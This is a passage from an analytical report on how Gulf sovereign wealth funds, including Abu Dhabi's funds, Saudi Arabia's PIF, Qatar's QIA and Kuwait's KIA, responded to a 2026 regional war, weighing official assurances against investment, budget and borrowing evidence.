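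The UAE was most likely seeking insurance against a dollar shortage. It had enough dollars in April but could not know how long the war would last or how many depositors would move their money out. A public American promise might by itself have persuaded some depositors to keep their money there.

None of this shows that Abu Dhabi's funds were short of cash or selling assets. Bessent told the senators that swap lines help prevent disorderly sales of US assets, so a swap line would have made it easier for the UAE to keep its investments unchanged. But within weeks of the public assurance, senior Emirati officials were privately preparing for a worse war, and a review of the funds would have been a similar precaution.

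### Investing abroad and at home

On 6 May the investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, told AFP (2026) that the funds "continue to deploy that capital actively at home and abroad" and that their long-term mandate had not changed. This was more specific than the March statement because he was talking about money the funds were investing at the time. But he gave no totals and did not say how much went abroad. His phrase "steady, disciplined deployment" could equally describe a slower pace or an unchanged one.

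Other ministers emphasised investment at home that week. Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and head of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), said it was now a priority rather than an option. Al Zeyoudi said that infrastructure and strategic projects would be "a key priority for the country moving forward", and that federal and local government bodies would invest in them directly, according to Gulf News' *Foreign Trade Minister says domestic projects will deepen resilience after disruption*. Neither proposed bringing money back from abroad, but more spending on domestic projects could leave the funds with less new money to invest elsewhere.

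The UAE had also just left OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, with effect from 1 May. This was a major change of economic policy, seven weeks after the foreign ministry had said that long-term priorities were the same. The March wording was loose enough to allow it, because the UAE could say that it was pursuing the same priorities by different means. Without OPEC's quotas the UAE could sell more oil, and AFP reported that it wanted the money for industries outside oil, including AI. ADNOC plans to raise its capacity from 3.4 million barrels a day before the war to 5 million by 2027.

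In June the UAE claimed to be ahead of schedule on its American pledge. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of Mubadala, met the US commerce secretary in Washington and said, "We are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago". According to the UAE Embassy, the two men reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE well ahead of its first-year targets, but the embassy published neither the targets nor the total invested. The first year began in May 2025, more than nine months before the war started, so a strong first year is poor evidence of what the UAE did after March.

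The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE–UK Economic Partnership Deepens as Investor Confidence Holds Amid Regional Disruption* (2026) reported in April that a sovereign investment partnership with Britain had reached nearly £30 billion, three times its original target. This figure has the same problem, because it is a running total. MGX's co-leadership of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round is a more concrete example of continued investment abroad. MGX's board reviewed the round in May, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

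### The council meeting in June

Abu Dhabi's leaders did review the funds at a meeting on 22 June. The meeting was held by the Investment Affairs Council, which works under the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, and led by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler and the chairman of both ADIA and MGX. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the council discussed the main investments made since January, plans for the second half of the year, and the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and ADNOC. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi assesses plans for sovereign funds in turbulent year* reported that the UAE's largest investment institutions "came under review" in a year marked by the war.

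The meeting was less exceptional than that suggests. The council had held a similar one on 3 June 2025, a date given in Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Investment Affairs Council* (2025). At that earlier meeting, it discussed investment plans and the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, ADNOC and L'imad's forerunner ADQ, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Investment Affairs Council*.

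The official account of the 2026 meeting is longer than the 2025 account and adds regional economic developments, their implications for investment and the plans for the second half of the year. Any investor would discuss these things during a nearby war. ADIA's board had discussed regional developments and its future strategy a month earlier, according to Sharjah 24's *ADIA's Board of Directors holds its first meeting for 2026* (2026).

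The June meeting is a public example of Abu Dhabi reviewing its funds' plans without announcing any change to them. It does not confirm the review that the unnamed official described, which had supposedly begun by 11 March.

### Ports outside the strait

L'imad's port investments are the clearest sign that the war influenced what an Abu Dhabi fund wanted to buy. L'imad plans to put billions of dollars into port infrastructure outside the Strait of Hormuz, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an October analysis by Robert Mogielnicki. It already controlled AD Ports, and in August it offered to take the company off the stock exchange. L'imad also owns Etihad Rail and has the logistics company Aramex in its portfolio, so it can connect ports on the UAE's eastern coast with the rest of the country.

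These investments meet an urgent national need. Iran had attacked Emirati oil tankers in the strait, and Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said in September that the country was building other routes so its energy exports would not be "held hostage", according to Reuters' *UAE says its energy exports will not be 'held hostage'* (2026). The same month, Emirates Global Aluminium, which Mubadala owns jointly with a Dubai state fund, signed an agreement to ship more metal from the east coast.

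But L'imad is poor evidence that the UAE as a whole turned inward. The fund, with roughly $300 billion in assets, was already weighted heavily towards local companies before the war. Mogielnicki notes that Gulf funds were already taking on larger roles at home. UAE officials also continued to promote investment abroad. WAM's *UAE International Investment Council advances outward FDI agenda at third board meeting* (2026) reports that on 23 August Al Zeyoudi chaired a meeting about moving Emirati capital into strategically important foreign markets during the rest of 2026.

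ADIA would be a better test because it has virtually no investments inside the UAE. Giving it a larger domestic role would, in Mogielnicki's view, be a major shift. No UAE official appears to have announced such a shift or withdrawn the 11 March assurance by December.

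## Saudi Arabia: assurances abroad and a larger share at home

Saudi Arabia's finance ministry was not immediately available to comment to Reuters on 11 March, Mills and colleagues reported. An unnamed Saudi source said PIF was essential to the kingdom's economic transformation and was not expected to revise its long-term investment plans because of the geopolitical situation.

This assurance was weaker than the UAE's. No institution issued it, and "not expected" is a forecast from someone whose position readers cannot judge. Reuters' paraphrase also ruled out only one cause, so PIF could revise its plans for other reasons without contradicting the source, and its strategy for 2021 to 2025 had just ended.

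Fifteen days later, on 26 March, PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, told a summit in Miami that the fund "remains committed to its investments around the world", in the wording that PIF (2026) distributed. He had little choice but to reassure that audience. An organisation affiliated with PIF runs the summit, and President Trump was the main speaker. According to Bloomberg's *Public Investment Fund Sticks to Overseas Deals as Regional Tensions Rise* (2026), Iran had by then hit Saudi Arabia's biggest oil refinery, and investors were worried that Gulf money would be pulled back home.

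Read strictly, his promise covered only what PIF already owned, so the fund could keep it without buying anything new abroad. Bloomberg also reported a plan that outsiders can check more easily. PIF planned to raise its total deployment to $70 billion a year after 2025 and to keep increasing the dollar amount it invested abroad, even while concentrating on the kingdom.

The finance minister, Mohammed Al Jadaan, was gloomier at the same summit. He said supply chain disruption was already worse than after the Covid pandemic and would get worse still if the war went on, according to Fitzgerald's *Iran war hangs over Saudi Arabia's FII summit in Miami*.

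### From 30 percent to 20

PIF's board, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, approved the fund's strategy for 2026 to 2030 in April. The strategy divides PIF's investments into three portfolios. The Vision Portfolio develops six groups of industries inside Saudi Arabia, the Strategic Portfolio manages the kingdom's largest companies and makes selected investments abroad, and the Financial Portfolio invests in global markets for returns. In its announcement on 15 April, PIF (2026) mentioned neither the war nor any split between investment at home and abroad.

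The National (2026) reported the same day that about 80 percent of the portfolio would go into domestic investments and 20 percent abroad, down from a peak of 30 percent. This looked like a retreat because it came seven weeks into a war and three weeks after the Miami speech.

According to a Financial Times report summarised in Stratfor's *Saudi Arabia* (2024), PIF held 30 percent of its assets abroad in 2020. The fund was much smaller then, and it did not hold 30 percent abroad in 2026. A $925 billion fund with that share abroad would have to bring home $92.5 billion to reach the new 20 percent target, reducing its foreign holdings from $277.5 billion to $185 billion.

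If a fund's foreign share falls from 30 to 20 percent, the value of its foreign holdings still rises if its total assets grow by more than half. PIF's assets grew by more than that, from around $530 billion in 2021 (PIF, 2026) to $925 billion. With those shares, its foreign holdings would have risen by $26 billion, from $159 billion to $185 billion.

Figures published over several years show that the share had reached its new level before the war:

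| Date | Share held abroad | Approximate value abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30% | probably under $159 billion |
| October 2024 | 21% | $195 billion |
| End of 2024 | 17% | $158 billion |
| End of 2025 | 20% | $180 billion |
| Target for 2026–30 | about 20% | depends on the fund's size |

The figure for the end of 2024 is calculated from the holdings listed in Argaam's *PIF AUM climbs 19% to SAR 3.42T by end-2024* (2025), and the 2025 figure comes from The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026). The drop from 21 to 17 percent over about two months in 2024 probably reflects different counting methods more than any sale. The foreign holdings grew by 12 percent in 2025.

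At the end of that year, PIF had 76 percent of its assets in local investments, 20 percent in international investments and 4 percent in its treasury. Counting the treasury assets as domestic makes the split 80 percent domestic and 20 percent international, so the April target required little change to the existing portfolio.

The change could be larger for new investments. AGSI's *The PIF’s 2026-30 Strategy Emerges Amid Heightened Regional Tensions, Uncertainty* compares the target of investing 80 percent locally with the 70 percent target for 2021 to 2025. If PIF invested $70 billion a year and applied those percentages to each year's spending, $14 billion would go abroad instead of $21 billion. That $7 billion reduction would affect foreign companies seeking their first Saudi investment, even if PIF sold none of its existing holdings.

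All of this depends on PIF growing, but its assets shrank by $10 billion in 2025 to around $900 billion, the first fall this decade, according to Semafor's *PIF’s assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026). The Japanese bank MUFG cites Global SWF's finding that PIF wrote down projects and infrastructure by $11.7 billion that year and transferred assets worth $20.5 billion to the finance ministry. If the fund stays at $900 billion, a 20 percent share abroad stays at $180 billion, and any new foreign purchase has to replace holdings that PIF sells or writes down.

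PIF does plan some divestment. In the fuller version of its strategy, published in August, PIF (2026) says its Strategic Portfolio will raise cash through stock market listings and sales, and transfer "non-strategic assets" to private owners. These plans seem to concern Saudi companies more than foreign holdings.

### How much of the shift the war caused

Al-Rumayyan had announced the 20 percent target sixteen months before the war, so the war cannot have caused it. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said PIF would reduce its international share to between 18 and 20 percent, and added that "the absolute dollar amount is still growing", The National (2024) reported. According to AGSI's analysis, the strategy had also been in preparation for some time, and five-year plans usually appear in the middle of a decade.

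Saudi Arabia was running budget deficits before the war too. In December 2025 the finance ministry forecast a deficit of 165.4 billion riyals ($44 billion) for 2026, after one of 245 billion riyals in 2025. Al Jadaan said the deficits were "by design" and would last until 2028. Hancock (2026) writes in *Saudi PIF’s governor wants the kingdom to become a global investment center* that Saudi Arabia has reported only one budget surplus since 2013, in 2022, when oil passed $100 a barrel.

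The government was also already cutting its largest building projects. Bloomberg reported that in the months before the war, officials in Riyadh ordered sweeping reviews of ambitious projects across the country. According to *Vision 2030 under pressure* (2026), a policy brief from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, a reassessment of Vision 2030 in January 2026 replaced the "drive for 'spectacle'" with a narrower focus on technology, mining, manufacturing and tourism, mostly to save money.

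The plans for Neom, a $500 billion development in the north-west of the country, had shrunk considerably. Its centrepiece was to be The Line, a city 106 miles long for nine million people. Hancock reported in June that the first phase of The Line would be 1.5 miles long, and that Neom's ski resort would no longer host the 2029 Asian Winter Games. PIF had lowered the value of Neom and its other giant projects by $8 billion in its accounts for 2024. In April Al-Rumayyan said that PIF had cancelled nothing at Neom and was only realigning its investments. He said that having The Line by 2030 was "not a must", but that having Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, by then was.

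The war gave Riyadh a new reason to want Oxagon, because its working port is on the Red Sea, across the country from the Strait of Hormuz. According to AGSI's analysis, the conflict made logistics more important in PIF's strategy and sped up work on other export routes. Chatham House's *How the Iran war is reshaping Saudi strategy* (2026) argues that the kingdom has little choice but to pay for better links between the Red Sea and the Gulf's main cities, and that its plans will take longer and cost more as a result. Like L'imad's spending on ports in the UAE, this domestic spending would have been hard for the government to put off.

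It is harder to show that a fall in oil income led PIF to invest a larger share at home. Saudi Arabia was exporting less oil, but at a much higher price. Aramco, the state oil company, reported first-quarter profit 26 percent higher than a year earlier, and AGSI's analysis suggests that PIF, which owns shares in Aramco, might receive higher dividends in 2027. PIF could also still borrow, and raised $7 billion from bond investors on 7 May in its first issue since the war began.

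Even so, the budget deficit had widened. Hancock wrote that the war "added fresh urgency" to PIF's need to choose projects that earn money. In a warning to companies that had relied on PIF's old spending habits, the American law firm Steptoe said the kingdom was cutting back because of the war.

The war may also have made the new plan harder to carry out. PIF wants private and foreign investors to pay for more of Saudi Arabia's development and tourists to fill its resorts, but both groups avoid war zones. Economists already expected 2026 to be a transitional year, according to Semafor's *Why Saudi is weathering the war shock better than most*, and the conflict made private investment even less certain. If investors stay away, PIF will have to put in more of its own money or build less.

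The war therefore had little to do with the 20 percent target or the scaling back of Neom. It more clearly affected which projects PIF now builds first and how quickly the kingdom dropped spending it considered optional.

### Golf and opera

PIF had spent more than $5 billion on LIV Golf, the league it launched in 2021 to compete with the American PGA Tour. In late April 2026 it said it would fund LIV only for the rest of that season. PIF said the long-term investment LIV needed was "no longer consistent with the current phase of PIF's investment strategy", and also blamed "current macro dynamics". The second phrase may refer to the war, but the first reason would have been enough on its own, because PIF had just promised higher returns and LIV needed large subsidies. PIF also cancelled its Saudi Arabia Snooker Masters tournament.

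LIV had a season's notice to find other funding but did not find it. It went into bankruptcy, and in November the investment firm BC Partners withdrew a proposed $300 million rescue, according to The National's *LIV Golf faces liquidation as $300m rescue deal collapses* (2026). The league then announced it would begin an orderly liquidation, as reported in The National's *LIV Golf to wind down after Saudi funding withdrawal* (2026).

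PIF did not leave sport altogether. It was an official partner of the 2026 World Cup, and Saudi Arabia is still preparing to host the tournament in 2034. In its LIV statement the fund called sport a priority sector for future investment.

The Metropolitan Opera's money was to come from another part of the state, the Ministry of Culture. The Met would have performed near Riyadh for three weeks every February in return for up to $200 million over eight years, according to Salazar, in *Peter Gelb's Saudi Deal Falls Apart Amidst Metropolitan Opera Financial Turmoil*. The two sides had announced the arrangement in September 2025, but when it fell through, the Met called it a "planned agreement" in a statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Met Opera says Saudi partnership has fallen through*. So the Met may never have had a commitment it could enforce.

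Peter Gelb, who runs the Met, said Saudi officials did blame the war in this case, citing the closed strait and the economic damage. They broke the news on a video call and said the kingdom would now fund only "essential" projects, according to The Standard's *Saudi Arabia withdraws potential US$200 million funding from NY Met Opera*. The Met's public explanation was "the current economic situation in Saudi Arabia".

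The public heard this explanation from Gelb, and the war may have been a polite excuse to leave a deal that someone in Riyadh already regretted. Spread evenly over eight years, the $200 million comes to $25 million a year, less than a thousandth of the deficit forecast for 2026. Cancelling the deal could not repair the budget, but it showed other ministries and foreign partners what sort of spending the government no longer wanted to defend.

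Both decisions fit the account an unnamed Gulf official gave in March, which included sponsorships among the things being reassessed. They are the best public evidence that Saudi Arabia was one of the three states the official referred to, but the evidence is indirect. PIF had reasons to drop LIV Golf even without a war, and the Ministry of Culture is not a sovereign wealth fund.

### The purchases that went ahead

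In August a group of investors led by PIF finished buying Electronic Arts. PIF's share of the price was nearly $29 billion, about 145 times what the Met had hoped to receive.

The purchase is weaker evidence of Saudi confidence than its size suggests, because PIF and its partners had signed the agreement in 2025 and could not easily have withdrawn. Completing it showed that PIF still had the money and honoured a signed commitment, but not whether the fund would have agreed to the same deal in April 2026.

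A smaller deal is better evidence on that point. In March, with the war under way, PIF's subsidiary Savvy Games Group agreed to buy the mobile games maker Moonton from the Chinese company ByteDance, in a deal that valued Moonton at $6 billion. Savvy must have begun negotiating before the war, but it had not yet signed and could still have withdrawn. PIF, Mubadala and QIA together invested almost $25 billion in the first quarter, according to Semafor.

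Gaming also fits the new strategy better than golf. PIF wants to own companies that make money, and Savvy already owns *Monopoly Go!*, a mobile game that has earned more than $5 billion in revenue.

The Electronic Arts purchase makes the 20 percent target harder to keep. If PIF added $29 billion of new money to the $180 billion it held abroad at the end of 2025, its foreign holdings would be $209 billion in a fund of about $929 billion, or 22.5 percent. To return to 20 percent without selling anything abroad, the fund would have to grow to $1,045 billion. If it stopped growing, PIF could have to sell foreign assets to meet a target that required no sales when Al-Rumayyan set it. The overshoot would be smaller if the $29 billion included shares PIF already owned.

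Saudi Arabia's $600 billion pledge to the United States is a separate matter, and PIF's figures do not clarify it. In an April email, a public relations firm working for PIF said that about 40 percent of the fund's international investments were in the United States, "totaling over $170 billion to date". Forty percent of the $180 billion in international investments is only $72 billion, so the larger figure must include something besides current holdings, such as past investments or purchases from American suppliers.

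In July PIF signed an agreement worth up to $15 billion with the US Export-Import Bank, a government lender that helps foreigners buy American products. The agreement sets out a framework for loans to help PIF's portfolio companies buy American goods and services. Such purchases might well count towards the pledge, although the financing would be American.

### Aramco and Humain

Artificial intelligence is one of the domestic areas the strategy protects. In May 2025, PIF launched Humain, which builds data centres and develops AI models. That October, four months before the war, PIF (2025) announced that Aramco would acquire a "significant minority stake" in Humain. PIF would keep the majority, and the two would combine their AI programmes in the company.

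The announcement described a proposed transaction on non-binding terms, so it was not yet a firm commitment. The deal would also bring in no outside money, because the Saudi state controls both Aramco and PIF. Aramco would cover part of the cost of Humain at a time when PIF had many other projects to pay for. That would help PIF, which wants to spend less of its own money on each project. But it would also tie Humain more closely to oil income, which PIF's investments are supposed to make less important.

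Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in Miami, "We will not be taking it easy in terms of our ambition." The company announced a deal with Turing, its first customer based in the United States.

The August strategy lists Humain among PIF's domestic businesses, under advanced manufacturing and innovation. But Humain has also invested in the American AI developer xAI. If PIF counts the whole company as a Saudi asset, that stake counts toward the 80 percent domestic share.

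## Qatar and Kuwait: no public answer in March

Mills and colleagues reported for Reuters on 11 March that Qatar's Finance Ministry had not responded to a request for comment and that the agency had been unable to get a comment from Kuwait's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Investment. They did not mention contacting the two countries' sovereign funds, QIA and KIA, which may not have been asked.

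A ministry's failure to comment is weak evidence that its state was one of the three. Ministries miss deadlines and often decline to discuss unconfirmed stories, and the Gulf ministries had been dealing with a war for twelve days. Saudi Arabia's finance ministry also gave no comment, so treating silence as an admission would make Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait the three. Saudi Arabia differed from the other two only in that an unnamed Saudi source had spoken to a reporter.

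We may learn more about Qatar and Kuwait from the Saudi and Emirati assurances than from their own silence. Under the invented assumptions used for the UAE, the two assurances raise the chance that Qatar was reviewing its investments from 75 to 83 percent, and they raise Kuwait's chance by the same amount. Qatar and Kuwait's dependence on the Strait of Hormuz is a firmer reason to suspect that they were looking for savings.

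Neither the governments of Qatar and Kuwait nor their sovereign funds appear to have addressed the review in public between March and December. The closest statement in March came from Majed al-Ansari, the spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry, who warned about the region "pulling investments" but did not say that Qatar was considering it.

### Ras Laffan and Qatar's lost surplus

QIA invests Qatar's budget surpluses, so the fund's growth depends on gas exports. Those exports had stopped when the official spoke to Reuters, but they might still have resumed within weeks. A week later, on 18 March and early on 19 March, missiles hit Ras Laffan, the site of the world's largest LNG plant. QatarEnergy expected repairs to take up to five years and to lose about $20 billion a year in revenue, according to The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026).

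The strikes damaged two of Qatar's 14 LNG trains, the production lines that cool gas into a liquid. S&P Global identified them as Trains 4 and 6. Together they could produce 12.8 million tons a year, or 17 percent of the country's export capacity. BNN Bloomberg's *Iran attack wipes out 17% of Qatar’s LNG capacity* (2026) reported that Saad al-Kaabi, the energy minister and head of QatarEnergy, told Reuters the trains would be out of use for three to five years. He also said the strikes had damaged one of Qatar's two plants for turning gas into liquid fuels.

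The closed strait blocked nearly all of Qatar's gas exports, but only for as long as tankers could not get through. The damage to Ras Laffan affected a much smaller share, which a peace deal would not restore. If QatarEnergy's estimate is right, the damage alone will cost between $60 billion and $100 billion over three to five years.

This upset QIA's plans because the fund had been expecting more gas revenue. Qatar had expected the ongoing expansion of its LNG production to bring in roughly $30 billion in additional revenue a year, according to a Bloomberg News article that Advisor Perspectives republished in June. A loss of $20 billion a year would offset two-thirds of that gain until the repairs were finished. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may assume different gas prices.

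Meanwhile Qatar had less money to spare. Alia Moubayed of the investment bank Jefferies projected a budget deficit of about 9 percent of GDP for 2026. In the second quarter the deficit more than doubled to €5 billion, according to Euronews' *Qatar’s budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption* (2026). Qatar had based its 2026 budget on a cautious oil price of $55 a barrel, but this was little help when it could not ship its gas.

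QIA could cover deficits of this size for years. Even a deficit of €5 billion every quarter would total €20 billion a year, a small fraction of its roughly $580 billion in assets. The war therefore threatened QIA's growth much more than its existing holdings.

### Reserves and budget cuts

Qatar's finance minister, Ali bin Ahmed Al Kuwari, told a conference in Los Angeles in May that the country's first line of financial defence was his ministry's Stabilisation Fund, followed by the central bank's reserves and then QIA's portfolio (Qatar News Agency, *Minister of Finance Participates in Panel Discussion at Milken Institute Global Conference*, 2026). If Qatar kept to that order, it would use up a good deal of other money before asking QIA to sell anything.

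Al Kuwari also said that Qatar was still carrying out its global investment strategy and that most new investments were still international, with an emphasis on the United States. This was the closest Qatar's government came to the UAE's March assurance, but he spoke eight weeks after it and did not mention the review.

S&P said Qatar was financing its 2026 deficit by borrowing and drawing down assets, according to Alhurra's *War Opens the Gulf’s ‘Vaults of the Future’* (2026). S&P counted QIA's holdings among the government's liquid assets, along with the Stabilisation Fund and central bank reserves. The drawdowns could have come from the other two, so this does not show that the government took money from QIA.

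The Financial Times went further and reported that Qatar had turned to QIA to help keep the economy stable and had told some government entities to cut their budgets by as much as 30 percent. On 25 August al-Ansari called the newspaper's figures inaccurate and said many had been taken out of context. According to Adly (2026), in *Qatar to continue pushing for return to negotiations*, al-Ansari said the cuts of up to 30 percent applied only to operating costs, not to salaries, capital projects or development plans.

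In correcting the story, al-Ansari confirmed that the government had adopted the cuts as a precaution at the start of the crisis. Qatar was therefore already looking for savings at about the time the unnamed official described a review. This is the best public evidence that Qatar was one of the three states, although the cuts concerned the running costs of government bodies, not QIA's investments.

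### What $500 billion over ten years would require

In May 2025 QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Al Sowaidi, promised that the fund would invest an additional $500 billion in the United States over the next decade. This pledge was narrower than the $1.2 trillion "economic exchange" the White House announced, and easier to check because it specified an investor and a period.

The whole sum equals 86 percent of QIA's assets. Spread evenly, it comes to $50 billion a year, or 8.6 percent of those assets. That is almost $4.2 billion a month for one country, while QIA spent about $1.2 billion a month worldwide through May 2026.

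QIA could get the money by reinvesting its profits, selling assets in other countries, borrowing, or receiving new money from the state. A 6 percent annual return on $580 billion would give it about $35 billion a year. Even if it reinvested all of that in the United States, it would need another $15 billion a year. An extra $30 billion a year in gas revenue could have closed that gap if the government passed on half of it. If the damage at Ras Laffan reduces the extra revenue to $10 billion, QIA would still be $5 billion a year short even if the government passed on all of it.

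QIA could still meet the pledge after a slow start. If it invested $20 billion a year in the United States for the first five years, it could reach the total by investing $80 billion a year for the next five. By then, the repaired trains and the expansion might be helping to fund it. The pledge is therefore almost impossible to test in 2026. The deadline is not firm either, as Semafor still described the plan as covering "the next 10 years" in May 2026, a year after Al Sowaidi made the pledge.

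### More deals, with less certainty about the increase

The June article described QIA as still making deals but said it might not be able to expand as planned. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the war had made a large surplus flowing into QIA less likely, which raised doubts about whether it could increase its investments as sharply as it had intended. A QIA spokesperson said the fund "continues to deploy capital at pace and scale" and was closely monitoring regional developments.

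Since the war began, QIA had joined funding rounds for the fitness tracker company Whoop and the satellite company Iceye, and had taken part in a $10.7 billion deal to buy the American utility AES. In May it agreed to invest $500 million with General Atlantic, an American private equity firm. The two would also look for new investments together, and QIA would help General Atlantic's portfolio companies expand in the Middle East. The agreement shows that QIA was willing to commit new money during the war, but the $500 million is only 1 percent of one year's share of the American pledge.

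More American deals followed. In July QIA joined a $1 billion funding round for the AI chip company SambaNova (The Peninsula, *Qatar Investment Authority participates in SambaNova's $1 billion Series E funding round*, 2026). In September it reached an agreement with JPMorgan that included a $15 billion portfolio of listed shares for the bank to manage and a $5 billion initiative in private markets (Martin, *Qatar Investment Authority deepens US ties with JPMorgan*, 2026). The total is large compared with $50 billion a year, but the $15 billion is not necessarily new investment, since QIA could fill the portfolio with money it already had in the stock market. QIA's $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with Brookfield dates from before the war.

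If Qatar needed cash from QIA, the fund could draw on its listed holdings before its property or its stakes in private companies. The listed holdings, which include shares in Glencore, Barclays and Iberdrola, were worth about $85 billion. QIA could sell small parts of them or use repurchase transactions, which work like short-term loans: an investor sells securities and agrees to buy them back later.

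Because of the war, QIA was also expected to help with reconstruction and support the domestic economy, according to Bloomberg's article. Rachel Ziemba, the political risk adviser, expected it to invest more in local infrastructure. In September Qatar launched Doha Investment, a platform to manage and expand QIA's domestic portfolio. On the same occasion the prime minister presented a five-year pipeline of projects and opportunities worth $60 billion, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar unveils 5-year pipeline of $60bn projects, opportunities* (2026). That averages $12 billion a year. If QIA had to pay for a large part of it, it would have less to invest in the United States, but the pipeline could also attract private and foreign money.

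*Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* (Warner and Martin, 2026) reported that QIA was still investing in October despite the government's lower revenue, and that its appetite for investment was similar to that of many other Gulf funds. Later that month Al Sowaidi told CNN's Becky Anderson in Doha that the conflict had not changed the fund's investment pace, although according to Global SWF, its monthly spending through May was 14 percent below the 2025 average. He acknowledged that a prolonged conflict could make financial markets riskier.

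Al Sowaidi said of the American pledge that QIA was preparing to invest more in line with the expected growth in LNG revenue (Varghese, 2026, *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*). The increase therefore still depended on gas income that the war had reduced and delayed. He also said that QIA's safety margins allowed it to meet the needs of current generations "when necessary", so the government could still ask it for money. But he planned to expand the New York office to between 40 and 45 employees within three years, which suggests that QIA did not expect to retreat from the United States.

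### Kuwait's two pools of money

Kuwait lost its oil exports too, but this had less effect on KIA's growth because the fund's savings had long stopped relying on new oil money. KIA dates from 1953 and is the world's oldest sovereign wealth fund, according to Al Sayegh and colleagues. It manages about $1 trillion in two separate pools:

| | General Reserve Fund | Future Generations Fund |
|---|---|---|
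| Purpose | Pays for the state budget | Saves for later generations |
| Money coming in | Oil revenue and other state income | Mostly its own reinvested returns |
| Main holdings | Cash, short-term deposits and mostly domestic assets | Long-term investments outside Kuwait |
| Government access | Routine, because it is the state's treasury | Loans within legal limits since September 2026 |

The Future Generations Fund holds most of the money. Since 2018 it has received only one small transfer from the finance ministry, in 2023, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Kuwait 'AA-/A-1+' Ratings Affirmed; Outlook Stable* (2026). The rest of its growth has come from returns. S&P expected KIA's assets to keep growing despite large government deficits, and estimated Kuwait's liquid assets at more than 550 percent of GDP in 2026.

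Kuwait can therefore have a budget crisis while its sovereign wealth fund grows. About 90 percent of government revenue is linked to oil, and in mid-March Kuwait's national oil company cut production from nearly 2.6 million barrels a day to 500,000. In April the country exported no crude, for the first time since the Gulf War ended in 1991. The lost income affected the General Reserve Fund first, while the savings pool kept earning money abroad.

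Kuwait's budget was weak before the war. The country had a deficit of 7.1 billion dinars, about $23.1 billion, in the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). Eleven months of that year came before the war. S&P attributed the larger deficit mainly to lower oil prices, although it estimated a deficit of only 4.8 billion dinars using a broader measure of government finances.

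For the following year, S&P forecast in May that the deficit would reach $28 billion, or 15 percent of GDP, assuming that shipping through the strait would begin to recover in the second half of 2026. By July, Kuwait had been unable to export oil for nearly five months, and the deficit could exceed 20 percent of GDP, according to Alexander (2026), in *KUWAIT*. Twenty percent would be about $37 billion, based on S&P's estimate of GDP.

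### Borrowing from investors

Kuwait had already begun to rely on debt. A law passed in March 2025 allows the government to owe up to 30 billion dinars, about $98 billion, and to borrow for as long as 50 years. That October it sold $11.25 billion of international bonds, its first since 2017. By mid-February 2026 the finance ministry had raised 5.96 billion dinars at home and abroad that fiscal year, according to Zawya's *Kuwait sells KWD150mln in domestic debt* (2026).

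On 15 March, four days after the Reuters report, Kuwait's finance minister authorised KIA and the central bank to borrow on the ministry's behalf, according to Arab Times' *MoF decree empowers KIA, CBK to secure state funding* (2026). The timing suggests a possible link to the review, but Kuwait had been borrowing for months, so the decision may have been administrative. The government also raised $2.15 billion that month by selling three-year notes privately to investors.

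In July Kuwait returned to the public market and sold $6 billion of bonds lasting three to ten years. The sale went ahead even though Iran had bombed the country in the days before, according to GlobalCapital's *Kuwait's $6bn is the perfect tonic for UAE bonds*. Investors received a somewhat better return than on existing bonds. The two foreign sales raised $8.15 billion, well under a third of the deficit S&P had forecast for the year.

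S&P expected the government to cover the rest from the General Reserve Fund, which it thought had enough cash in May. It warned that a prolonged loss of oil revenue could strain the fund, but did not include that in its main forecast.

### Permission to use the savings

On 1 September Kuwait issued a decree amending the 1976 law that created the Future Generations Fund. The decree allows the government to borrow from the fund and put the money into the General Reserve Fund. According to Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026), this ended a decades-old restriction.

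The decree limits the government's borrowing in any year to the fund's average returns over the previous five audited fiscal years, and caps its total outstanding loans at 10 percent of the fund's net assets. The cabinet must approve every loan and set a repayment schedule.

KIA does not publish enough to calculate these limits exactly. If the Future Generations Fund holds $900 billion and has earned an average of 6 percent a year, the government could borrow up to $54 billion in one year and $90 billion in total. It could cover a whole deficit of $37 billion this way, but if it did so every year, it would reach the total limit in the third year.

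The yearly limit is meant to protect the fund's capital, since on average the government can borrow only what the fund earns. But returns can include gains on shares the fund has not sold, so KIA might have to sell investments to provide cash even if the government stays within the limit. The fund also cannot reinvest abroad the money it lends to the government, so heavy borrowing would slow its foreign investment even if KIA announced no change of strategy.

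Repaying the loans takes priority over other uses of state revenue, and the government may reduce or write them off only by law. The need for a law is a weaker safeguard while parliament is suspended. The emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years, and during that time he issues laws by decree after the cabinet approves them.

Kuwait used its savings to help pay for reconstruction after Iraq invaded in 1990, and the government later moved assets between the savings pool and the General Reserve Fund. Mohammed Ramadan, a former adviser to the finance minister, told Alhurra that the important change this time was the formal system for borrowing. He described the savings pool as extremely large and the General Reserve Fund as weak.

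The decree allowed the government to borrow but did not transfer any money. It is still a clearer change to the rules of a sovereign wealth fund than anything the other three states announced. It fits the official's account in March of governments looking for ways to cover war losses. However, it came almost six months later and deals with loans to the budget, while the official had spoken of selling assets and withdrawing pledges. Kuwait might also have needed the decree even if there had been no review, because its spending had exceeded its income for years.

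### KIA and Helix

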